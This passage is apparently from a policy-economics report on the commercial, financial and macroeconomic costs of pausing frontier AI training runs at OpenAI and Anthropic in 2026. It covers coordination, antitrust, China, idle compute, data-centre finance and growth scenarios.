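OpenAI has acknowledged that it released Astra later than it otherwise would have, which is the clearest effect of any of these pauses on customers, but the length of the delay is not public. The September pause left no visible gap in releases, since an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same week it disclosed its summer pause. Anthropic's next generation of models could not have reached customers for months even if pretraining had begun in November, so the latest delay cannot have affected sales yet.

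A loss of customers is equally hard to find. By 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that is turning customers away loses few sales by releasing a model late, though it does lose what it could have earned in the weeks before the release.

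Investors were disappointed in OpenAI before August. 刘 reports that its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. That quarter ended in June, so the pauses did not cause these results. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, the quarter of its summer pause. But a pause on unreleased models can reduce sales in the same quarter only if it delays a release that was nearly ready. Price cuts and stronger rivals are simpler explanations.

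The only immediate market reaction we have is Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see the news as a disaster, but we can't conclude that they welcomed it, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and its price was volatile. In Gan's main case, a six-week delay by one laboratory costs it 3.7% of its value, a loss that a one-day rise of 15.9% could easily hide.

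The true effect may be smaller because the pauses partly offset each other. In Gan's contest, a laboratory's odds depend only on the gap between its finishing time and its rivals'. OpenAI's two halts add up to 25 days, not counting the longer delay to its largest run. If Anthropic loses six weeks, it therefore falls only about two and a half weeks further behind OpenAI, its main rival. The laboratories got some of the benefit of slowing together even though they paused separately.

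### Amodei's case for coordination

In his September essay, Amodei explains why he now supports a deliberate slowdown, which he thought made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act effectively in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. Researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

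He proposes three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

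Amodei expects coordination to protect developers' commercial advantage, which matches Gan's result that a delay costs much less when rivals delay too. The evaluators matter because a company that secretly kept going while the others slowed would gain a large lead, and if nobody could detect this, each company would have reason to suspect the rest.

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to commit to restraint in advance. It had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, and its explanation began with the case of a single developer pausing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company has still paused twice since then, but for periods it chose itself.

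A voluntary safety agreement does not necessarily slow AI development. On 29 September, five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It includes no penalties or speed limit. Gan models such an accord by raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the additional compute from customers. If they did the same safety research under a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

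Amodei therefore asks for legislation in his November essay. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to build better AI, and block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". A law would bind every American developer at once, so no American company would have to slow down alone. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and it could favour the companies that helped to write it.

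### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Before Amodei published either essay, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire accused Anthropic of using export controls to justify wider regulation that would entrench the company's position. The piece argued that restrictions on open-source AI would hurt start-ups, universities and small businesses.

A slowdown that affects all developers proportionally preserves the leader's advantage for longer, while a pause that stops only the largest training runs erodes it faster. Suppose the leader trains with 100 units of compute and a challenger with 25. The leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and the challenger's eightfold, so the challenger catches up after two years. If a rule makes both take twice as long to achieve the same growth, the challenger catches up after four years. If the rule instead forbids only training runs above 100 units, the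 challenger catches up in eight months.

Compliance also has fixed costs, such as audits and security against foreign spies, which burden a start-up more than a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rules only above a high threshold of compute or capability. A challenger would then bear the full cost only when it approached the frontier, although that is also when it would become a serious competitor.

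Fewer laboratories might mean a slower race. In Gan's model, having two laboratories instead of three reduces the research share from 50% to 11%, and the takeoff period lasts 28 months. With four or five laboratories, it lasts less than 15 months. This gives the safety argument for entrenchment some support, but the model does not include prices. A policy that slowed progress by protecting two companies would delay new models and probably also raise the price of existing ones, because customers would have only two suppliers.

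### Antitrust law

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less at their customers' expense, and a joint slowdown could have that effect. At a company meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Talks between rivals about such a pause are legally sensitive even if everyone's motive is safety.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

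Gan points to US Department of Justice guidance on joint research and standard setting. Courts judge qualifying arrangements under a rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks this model supports treating safety standards and research pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, but notes that it does not prove an exemption harmless. A slower pace affects customers in much the same way as an agreement to withhold better products. The safety benefit would have to be large enough to justify this effect, and a court may not be well placed to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe.

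Companies can avoid much of the legal problem by acting separately. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced their pauses as their own decisions, and a company does not make an agreement merely by stopping its own training. The subscribers' lawsuit tests how far public statements can go before they count as an agreement. If Congress or a regulator set the pace, the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves. That would deal with the legal objection but leave the cost to customers unchanged.

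### China

The most politically powerful objection to slowing alone is that Chinese developers would keep going. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China "by a lot". The two governments had just agreed to share information about AI dangers, but not to limit the speed of development.

Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would last six to twelve months. If American developers worked at half speed, it would last one to two years. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead if other American companies do the same, and less if they do not.

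Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, although these figures assume it does not. Developers who follow closely rely on distillation and learn from the leaders' products which ideas work, so they might have trouble moving past the frontier if the leaders stopped advancing it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies have recently made this kind of copying harder and that Chinese developers have begun to fall behind as a result. If that is right, the American lead would last longer than the simple calculation suggests.

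Export controls are the other part of the reply. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute because of their own innovation and controls on chip sales. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If tighter controls held Chinese developers to three quarters of the former American pace, American developers could work at half speed for two to four years before losing a lead of six to twelve months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, since it benefits when its competitors have fewer chips. The Daily Wire piece accepts that controls may slow China in the short term but doubts that they are a sufficient strategy on their own.

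Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument is persuasive for a slowdown of a few months, but for one lasting several years it depends on controls working the whole time or on an agreement with China that both sides could verify.

The economic part of the objection differs from the military one. If Chinese laboratories overtook slowed American ones and sold their models abroad, the American companies would lose a lot of revenue, but users would lose fairly little because many would get the better models anyway. If governments or employers barred those models for security reasons, their own users would have to wait longer for equally good ones.

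## What happens to the chips, the data centres and the investment

A laboratory that pauses a training run still bears most of the cost of the equipment the run would have used, because the chips lose value as they age and the data centre's rent is still due. The amount it wastes depends on what else it can use the chips for during the pause.

### One idle cluster

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a cluster of 100,000 chips cost $4 billion, including servers and networking, and had a useful life of four years, its depreciation would be $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. If the whole cluster stood idle for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, the owner would incur $30 million of depreciation and get no use from the equipment. Over six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's present delay, the figure would be $115 million. If the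 equipment lasted six years instead of four, both figures would be a third lower.

The owner also pays for finance and electricity. Interest at 7% on the full $4 billion adds almost $0.8 million a day. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, model sites where eight chips and their supporting equipment draw 7.3 kilowatts on average, or 91 megawatts for 100,000 chips before cooling. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $220,000 a day. The owner saves most of this by switching the chips off, but still has to pay the utility's charge for capacity.

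OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip. The rent has to cover the building, power, interest and the owner's profit as well as the chip itself. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day, so six idle weeks would cost about $150 million to $300 million.

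Long contracts prevent a laboratory from returning the chips for those weeks. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so its payments are delayed if a cloud company finishes a data centre late, but not if Anthropic pauses training. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres that partners build and manage for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, or about $69 million a day before interest.

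The pause does not add to these bills, because the laboratory would have paid them anyway. The laboratory loses the work the chips would have done. Adding the depreciation to the sales lost because a model is late would therefore count the same loss twice, since the laboratory bought the chips to make those sales.

### How much of the compute a pause stops

A pause on the largest runs stops only a small part of a laboratory's computing. Denain and Wu found that final training runs, including post-training, accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments and other preparatory work.

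MiniMax spends a higher share on final runs, perhaps because a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some experiments, but Z.ai is also behind and its share is close to OpenAI's. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably higher than their share of spending.

Serving users, or inference, takes much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, whereas research had taken more in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI puts 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of 60 to 40. Anthropic's balance has since moved further towards research. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic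 Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan calculates that at least 73% of the spending went on something other than serving paying customers.

If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they took about 5% of all its compute. The company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of that year, so its final runs would have occupied about 85,000 on average. The imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips is therefore a reasonable size for such a pause, although a single large run can occupy many more chips while it lasts.

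The same shares give a rough ceiling on the cost of Anthropic's six-week delay. The company's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 73% of that went on research and final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research spending, six weeks of final runs would cost $320 million to $750 million, or 4% to 10% of Anthropic's revenue over six weeks. Anthropic postponed only pretraining, so the true ceiling is lower.

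OpenAI's September pause was shorter but covered more kinds of work. The company had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that was for research and all research had stopped for 11 days, about $750 million of computing would have gone unused. Less capable models kept running, so OpenAI's actual loss must also have been well below that.

### Moving chips to other work

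These figures are upper bounds on wasted hardware spending because the chips need not stand idle. The easiest way to keep using them is to change the order of the work. For example, a laboratory that planned to train a large model in December and run experiments in February could swap the two, which would delay the model by two months but waste no computing. This works less well in a longer pause, because the laboratory eventually runs out of experiments that are worth doing without a larger training run to follow.

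Companies can use the chips for longer by serving customers with them, if the hardware is suitable. Anthropic cannot count on this for all its chips. As Gan points out, the company warns in its stock-market filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new ones.

Software can reduce this problem. Anthropic uses four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini describes a program that decides which chips and cloud to use for each piece of work. Anthropic says the program took years of significant investment. A laboratory without such a program might have spare chips of one kind while its customers waited for another.

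Even when chips moved from training are suitable for serving customers, each additional one adds less value than those already in use. Gan assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute used to provide them, so 10% more compute adds 4.9% to their value. On that assumption, a chip moved from training adds about half as much value as the average chip already serving customers.

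Chips moved from training to serving customers could cover their cost even if they earned only half the average revenue. Anthropic took in $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so a chip that earned half as much would bring in $3.40 for each dollar of its cost. This works only while customers are waiting for capacity, as they were for much of 2026. The laboratory must have expected training to be worth more than this, or it would have moved the chips already. Moving them recovers the cost of the hardware but gives up whatever extra value the new model would have brought.

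A company that has no use for its chips may be able to rent them out. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. If every laboratory paused at once, fewer companies would want to rent clusters for training, but those that serve existing models could still rent suitable chips.

### What earlier compute is worth

Developers pay heavily to get computing power sooner, and their reasons help to separate the cost of pausing training from the cost of building more slowly. In some American regions, a new data centre waits more than five years for a grid connection, and waiting lists for gas turbines run from four to seven years. Newkirk and colleagues compare grid connections and gas turbines with solar panels and batteries built on site. For each option, they add the value of the computing that the developer forgoes while waiting to the cost of energy.

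The fastest design connects solar panels and batteries directly to the data centre's direct-current wiring. It is rarely the cheapest source of energy, but when the cost of forgone computing is included, it has the lowest total cost in 85% of American locations, or in 55% if gas plants arrive sooner than expected. These results depend on the assumed value of an hour of chip time.

Opening a data centre sooner matters more to a developer than the price of electricity. At $2 per chip-hour, a month's use of 100,000 chips is worth $146 million, while their electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs less than $7 million before cooling. A developer could therefore pay twice as much for electricity for almost two years and still gain by opening a month earlier. The gain is smaller if the developer can delay buying the chips until the power is ready, because it then isn't paying for idle hardware.

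A finished data centre still has its power and chips during a training pause, so it keeps most of its value if other work can fill it. If the pause makes a company postpone building the data centre, all the computing it would have provided in those months is lost, including what customers would have used. However, developers in less of a hurry to build could choose cheaper sources of power.

### When a training pause would reduce building

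Pausing the largest training runs would directly free only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If research took 50% to 60% of the developers' compute, and final training runs took 10% to 23% of that research compute, those runs accounted for at most 2% to 7% of the world's total.

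Data-centre companies, however, build for the demand they expect in later years, so the growth that a pause prevents matters more to them than the computing it frees. A hypothetical laboratory has one unit of compute, half for research and half for users. Final training runs take a tenth of the research compute. The compute for every use would normally triple in a year, about as fast as OpenAI's power capacity has grown. The table shows how much new capacity the laboratory would need under different restrictions.

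| What happens during the year | Capacity at the end | New capacity needed, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Everything triples | 3.0 | – |
| Final runs stop growing, everything else triples | 2.9 | 5% less |
| All research stops growing, use by customers triples | 2.0 | 50% less |
| All research stops growing, use by customers doubles | 1.5 | 75% less |

A limit on final training runs alone would barely affect data centre construction as long as customers kept using more AI, but a limit on all research compute could halve it. Construction could fall further if customers lost interest without new models, or if companies expected a temporary limit to become permanent.

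A pause or slowdown would take time to affect construction. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the capacity. Gan notes that a laboratory unable to use its spare compute would build less, but only after a delay. Over a few months, the main risk to construction would come from finance.

If a pause merely stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing, the company would be unable to meet its commitments, most of which are for computing, out of sales. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due in the first year. The company says in its filing, which Kahn quotes, that it "must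 grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. That plan should cover a pause of several weeks in pretraining, because the main effect on sales would come months later and might be small. A pause of several years might push sales below the level Anthropic planned for, and the company could then try to renegotiate its contracts, sell more shares or borrow.

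Suppliers and lenders already share the risk. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the American building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for systems built around Google's AI chips. The chip company Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying. Much of the money was lent before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so those lenders were relying on future growth. If a pause made lenders doubt the next few years of growth, they could refuse to finance new data centres long before anyone defaulted on existing debt.

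The largest technology companies can rely more on their own income. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to make up to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, Fortune reported in October 2026. The same month, The Next Web cited a Bloomberg count showing that the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These companies also need data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers, so they would have some use for new capacity even if frontier training slowed.

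### AI investment and American growth

Estimates of how much of American economic growth comes from this spending range from almost none to almost all. Much of the disagreement is about imports. Suppose a company buys $100 of chips from abroad and pays American builders $50 to house them. Investment rises by $150, but GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the $100 of imports and the project adds $50 to American GDP. A calculation that ignored imports would count the full $150.

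Gizmodo reports competing estimates of how much technology investment contributed to economic growth in 2025. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth in the third quarter. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said that AI-related investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year.

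Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen of the Federal Reserve Board that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. It would have added more without imported parts, since net imports of computers and their components alone subtracted 0.45 points.

| Period | Estimate by | What counts | Share of US growth |
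|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | Information-processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | St. Louis Fed | AI-related investment | 39% |
| 2025 | Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | AI investment | "Basically zero" |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto, Thieu and Allen | AI spending, reduced by imported parts | About 35% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, ING | Information processing, software and data centres, before subtracting imports | 50.2% |
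| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley, ING | Computers, related equipment and software only, before subtracting imports | 44% |

The broad categories also include computers and software that firms would have bought without AI. The Federal Reserve Board estimate of about a third is the most useful for judging a pause, because it is recent, focuses on AI and takes account of imports. If data-centre building fell, much of the damage would occur in the countries that make the chips. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15%.

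Investment adds to growth only when it rises. If the four technology companies spent $740 billion again next year and prices did not change, they would employ as many builders and buy as many chips as in this record year, but add nothing to growth. To repeat this year's increase, they would have to spend about $1.07 trillion. Part of the boost will therefore fade even without a pause. Hatzius expects the boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*).

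### The recession argument

The case for expecting a recession starts by subtracting AI spending's contribution to growth, which was 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter. Growth would have been about 1.4% if AI spending had been flat, and about 0.6% if it had fallen as fast as it rose. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports a similar calculation by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics. The firm's analysts called the weakness outside AI "worryingly broad-based", which suggests that no other industry was ready to replace lost AI orders.

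Falling share prices could add to the damage, because people spend less when their savings shrink. Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI shares raised American consumer spending enough over the past year to add 0.25% to GDP. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth did not grow in real terms during 2026, which would take a fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December. If AI investment also fell as fast as it had risen, growth would be roughly zero. In Bayesian Investor's model of a pause, the S&P 500 falls by at least three times that 7%.

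AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, though a pause was not the main reason. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November and stood about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Investors can evidently lose confidence in the boom while laboratories are still scaling quickly, so some of the losses people would blame on a pause might have happened without it.

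In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answers a reader who fears that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and force politicians to keep racing. Yglesias objects that subtracting data centres from GDP changes one part of the economy while holding the rest fixed, which he calls "partial equilibrium thinking". He argues that without the data centres, their resources would be used elsewhere. Electricians could wire factories and houses, and the money could finance other projects.

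There is some evidence that AI is displacing other activity. Long-term interest rates in developed economies have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, and Hatzius attributes part of the rise to AI-linked borrowing, along with large government deficits. He estimates that the rise will subtract a cumulative 0.6% from GDP if it lasts. Less borrowing for data centres would relieve some of the upward pressure on rates, which would help people who want a mortgage and firms that want to expand.

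Electrical equipment is scarce too. Newkirk and colleagues describe multi-year backlogs for transformers and other equipment that the wider grid also needs. They cite a report for Virginia's legislature that found data-centre expansion could raise a typical household's electricity bill by $37 a month. Slower building would free equipment for other customers and spare households part of that increase.

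Pantheon's finding therefore has two possible explanations. Other firms may be investing little because the economy is weak, in which case a fall in AI spending would weaken it further. Or they may be investing little partly because AI has made credit and equipment expensive, in which case they would invest more if AI spending fell. Both explanations could hold, for different firms.

The argument that workers, factories and money would move to other uses is stronger for the long run than for the first year. A factory designed to make AI chips cannot quickly switch to making transformers, and an electrician in Texas may not want to move to where houses are being built. A central bank can cut interest rates, but firms need time to plan new projects. If the collapse of an AI boom left lenders with large losses, they might also refuse credit to healthy companies. The speed of the fall in investment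 therefore matters a great deal. A slowdown announced two years in advance would let builders finish their current projects and find others, whereas a sudden legal stop could leave many of them without work at the same time.

This fall in demand has a different cost from the loss of the data centres themselves. Suppose companies invest $100 billion less in data centres for one year, and would have spent $60 billion of that on imports. Demand for American production then falls by $40 billion. If half of the affected workers and equipment are employed elsewhere within the year and the rest soon afterwards, the one-time loss to the country is about $20 billion of output.

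The lasting loss depends on what the $100 billion would have earned in data centres. If they would have returned 12% a year and the money instead goes into projects that return 8%, the economy loses $4 billion a year for as long as the data centres would have lasted. If they would have returned only 3%, because companies were building too many, the economy gains $5 billion a year. A slowdown might therefore leave the country richer in the end even if a recession follows, and it could be expensive without a recession if the missing computing power would have been very valuable.

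A pause of some months in the largest training runs seems unlikely to cause a recession if companies can keep selling their models. It would free little computing power, and customers' growing use would soon absorb most of that. A limit on all research compute for several years would be much more dangerous, because it could halve the demand for new data centres at companies whose lenders are counting on rapid growth.

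## What society forgoes when better models arrive later

The social cost of a scaling pause is the output and welfare society would have with continued scaling, minus what it would have with full use of existing models, summed over all the years in which the two paths differ.

Most growth forecasts do not measure this difference, because they compare a world with AI to a world without it. Suppose an economy would produce 100 without AI, 108 if it fully exploited today's models, and 112 if it also had better ones. A forecaster would report a gain of 12, but freezing the frontier would lose only 4 of that. Another forecaster could reach the same total by expecting 2 from today's models and 10 from later ones, in which case a freeze would lose 10. The forecast gain is therefore an upper limit on the cost of a freeze, and the actual cost could be far lower.

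### Tools and agents

The closest published comparison is in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report that models two worlds. In "Tool World", AI makes people more productive but never works without them, so population still limits the number of workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace both, and they become able to replicate themselves at some point between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each world from 2025 to 2045, varying uncertain quantities such as how many agents a given amount of compute can support.

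The economy grows by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The mean gap is 3.8 percentage points, but the median is only 2.6, because extremely fast growth in a few simulations raises the mean. Tool World grows faster in 2% of simulations because the agents are inefficient and short of compute. Agent World usually grows faster because agents add to both the general workforce and the research workforce. Growth barely improves where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but is at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045 where they make up at least 90% of it.

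A frozen frontier would fall between these worlds. Existing agents can do long software tasks unsupervised, which Tool World rules out, but they cannot replace most workers. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, substitute perfectly for people and cause no major transition costs, and therefore treats the results as an upper bound on the gains. The 3.8-point gap is therefore probably too large to use as the annual cost of a freeze.

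Sytsma also estimates the value of agents starting to replicate a year earlier. The median estimate is 0.6 of a year's GDP, counting output up to 2045 and discounting it at 8% a year. But the formula counts all growth in output after replication starts, including growth from population and ordinary investment that would have happened anyway. The same formula gives about 0.2 for an economy growing at 1.8% a year, Sytsma's baseline without AI. Subtracting this leaves roughly 0.4 of a year's GDP in the median case, and almost nothing at the low end of Sytsma's range, which is also 0.2.

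### One year on a $30 trillion economy

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States, and later models would add 0.4 percentage points to its annual growth. A year without that contribution would leave annual output about $120 billion lower, or about $3.9 trillion lower if the models would add 13 points.

If laboratories never make up the lost year, output stays below the unpaused path by at least that much every year. If they make it up steadily over the following year, the total loss is about $120 billion or $3.9 trillion, spread over two years. Slow adoption would delay either loss. In the logarithmic lag model, only about 9% of the eventual shortfall has reached users by the end of a one-year pause.

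The two growth figures correspond to the modest and extreme scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They divide the economy into tasks and assume that AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs. Three quantities determine how much AI raises productivity:

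- m, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by what workers are paid for them
- d, the share of those tasks that people or firms actually carry out with AI
- a, the average productivity gain each time they do so, in logarithms

Labour receives about 60% of national income, so productivity across the economy rises by approximately

0.6 × m × d × a.

Korinek and colleagues put m at 14% and d at 10% in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, m reaches 50% and d reaches 60% by 2030, and AI more than doubles productivity on each task (a = 0.80). The formula gives a productivity gain of 14%, close to the exact result of 13%. GDP rises much more, by 32%, mainly because AI makes additional equipment and computing power more profitable, so firms invest more in both.

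The formula separates the capability of models (m and a) from how widely people use them (d), so we can estimate how much of the growth a pause would remove. Between 2029 and 2030 in the modest scenario, m rises by 10%, d rises by 21% and a stays the same, so capability accounts for about a third of the growth in the product of the three. In the extreme scenario, m rises by 22%, a by 14% and d by 44%, and capability accounts for nearly half. The last column of the table applies these shares to the gain in GDP growth. These estimates are rough because GDP does not rise exactly in proportion to the product.

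| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | Points above growth without AI | One year of that gain, on $30 trillion | Part due to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 0.4 | $120 billion | About $40 billion |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 3.4 | $1.0 trillion | About $440 billion |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 13.4 | $4.0 trillion | About $1.9 trillion |

Even the last column may be too high. The starting value of m comes from observed use of Claude, and it counts a task as zero if people seldom give it to Claude, even when Claude could do it well. Some of the later rise in m would therefore come from wider use of existing models. The starting values of a come from field trials and leading firms. They are only about a quarter of the gain that other researchers estimated from conversations with Claude, which was 1.6, or finishing a task in a fifth of the time.

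If people used AI for every instance of the 14% of tasks it already affects, and gained 1.6 each time, productivity would rise by about 13%. That would match the extreme scenario for 2030 without any new model. Few firms could achieve this, since somebody has to check the work, but the calculation shows how much the cost of a freeze depends on what "fully exploited" means.

The table may also understate the cost, because the equations leave out robots and some of the ways AI research speeds up further automation. They also assume that the economy would keep growing at 2% without AI.

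Output is only part of welfare, and a delay would help some people and hurt others. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Wages in manual and other non-cognitive jobs are 34% higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, and 18% of them are unemployed. A year's delay would cost investors and electricians money while giving office workers another year at their old pay. It could also reduce unemployment if it allowed more time for jobs to open up in other occupations for people leaving office work.

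### Why better AI might not mean much faster growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. Even that would be a huge change, because an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Moll and Imas recommend thinking about such totals first, because an annual rate that sounds modest can have large consequences.

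They accept that standard theory allows an explosion. Ordinarily, each new machine adds less than the last because there are not enough people to work with it. If machines replace workers too, that limit disappears. But Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once:

- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on what AI can produce, instead of on things like personal care or scarce land
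- there are buyers for the additional output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value
- AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively

Better models would help most with the first and last of these. They cannot make people want more of what AI produces, and they could make cyber incidents worse. So even much more capable models might leave growth limited by something else.

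Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on a similar idea, which they call weak links. Like code and review in software, most tasks in production are poor substitutes for one another. If AI performed tasks that account for a share s of GDP with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ again measures how easily one task can replace another. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth.

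That result is very sensitive to σ. Automating all cognitive labour would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. The formula gives a one-off rise in the level of output, so it doesn't rule out years of fast growth while output rises to that level.

To project growth over time, Jones and Tonetti also include the effect of automation on research. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. That adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth on average, close to the modest scenario. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. But that simulation starts with growth at 4.2%, much faster than the American economy has been growing.

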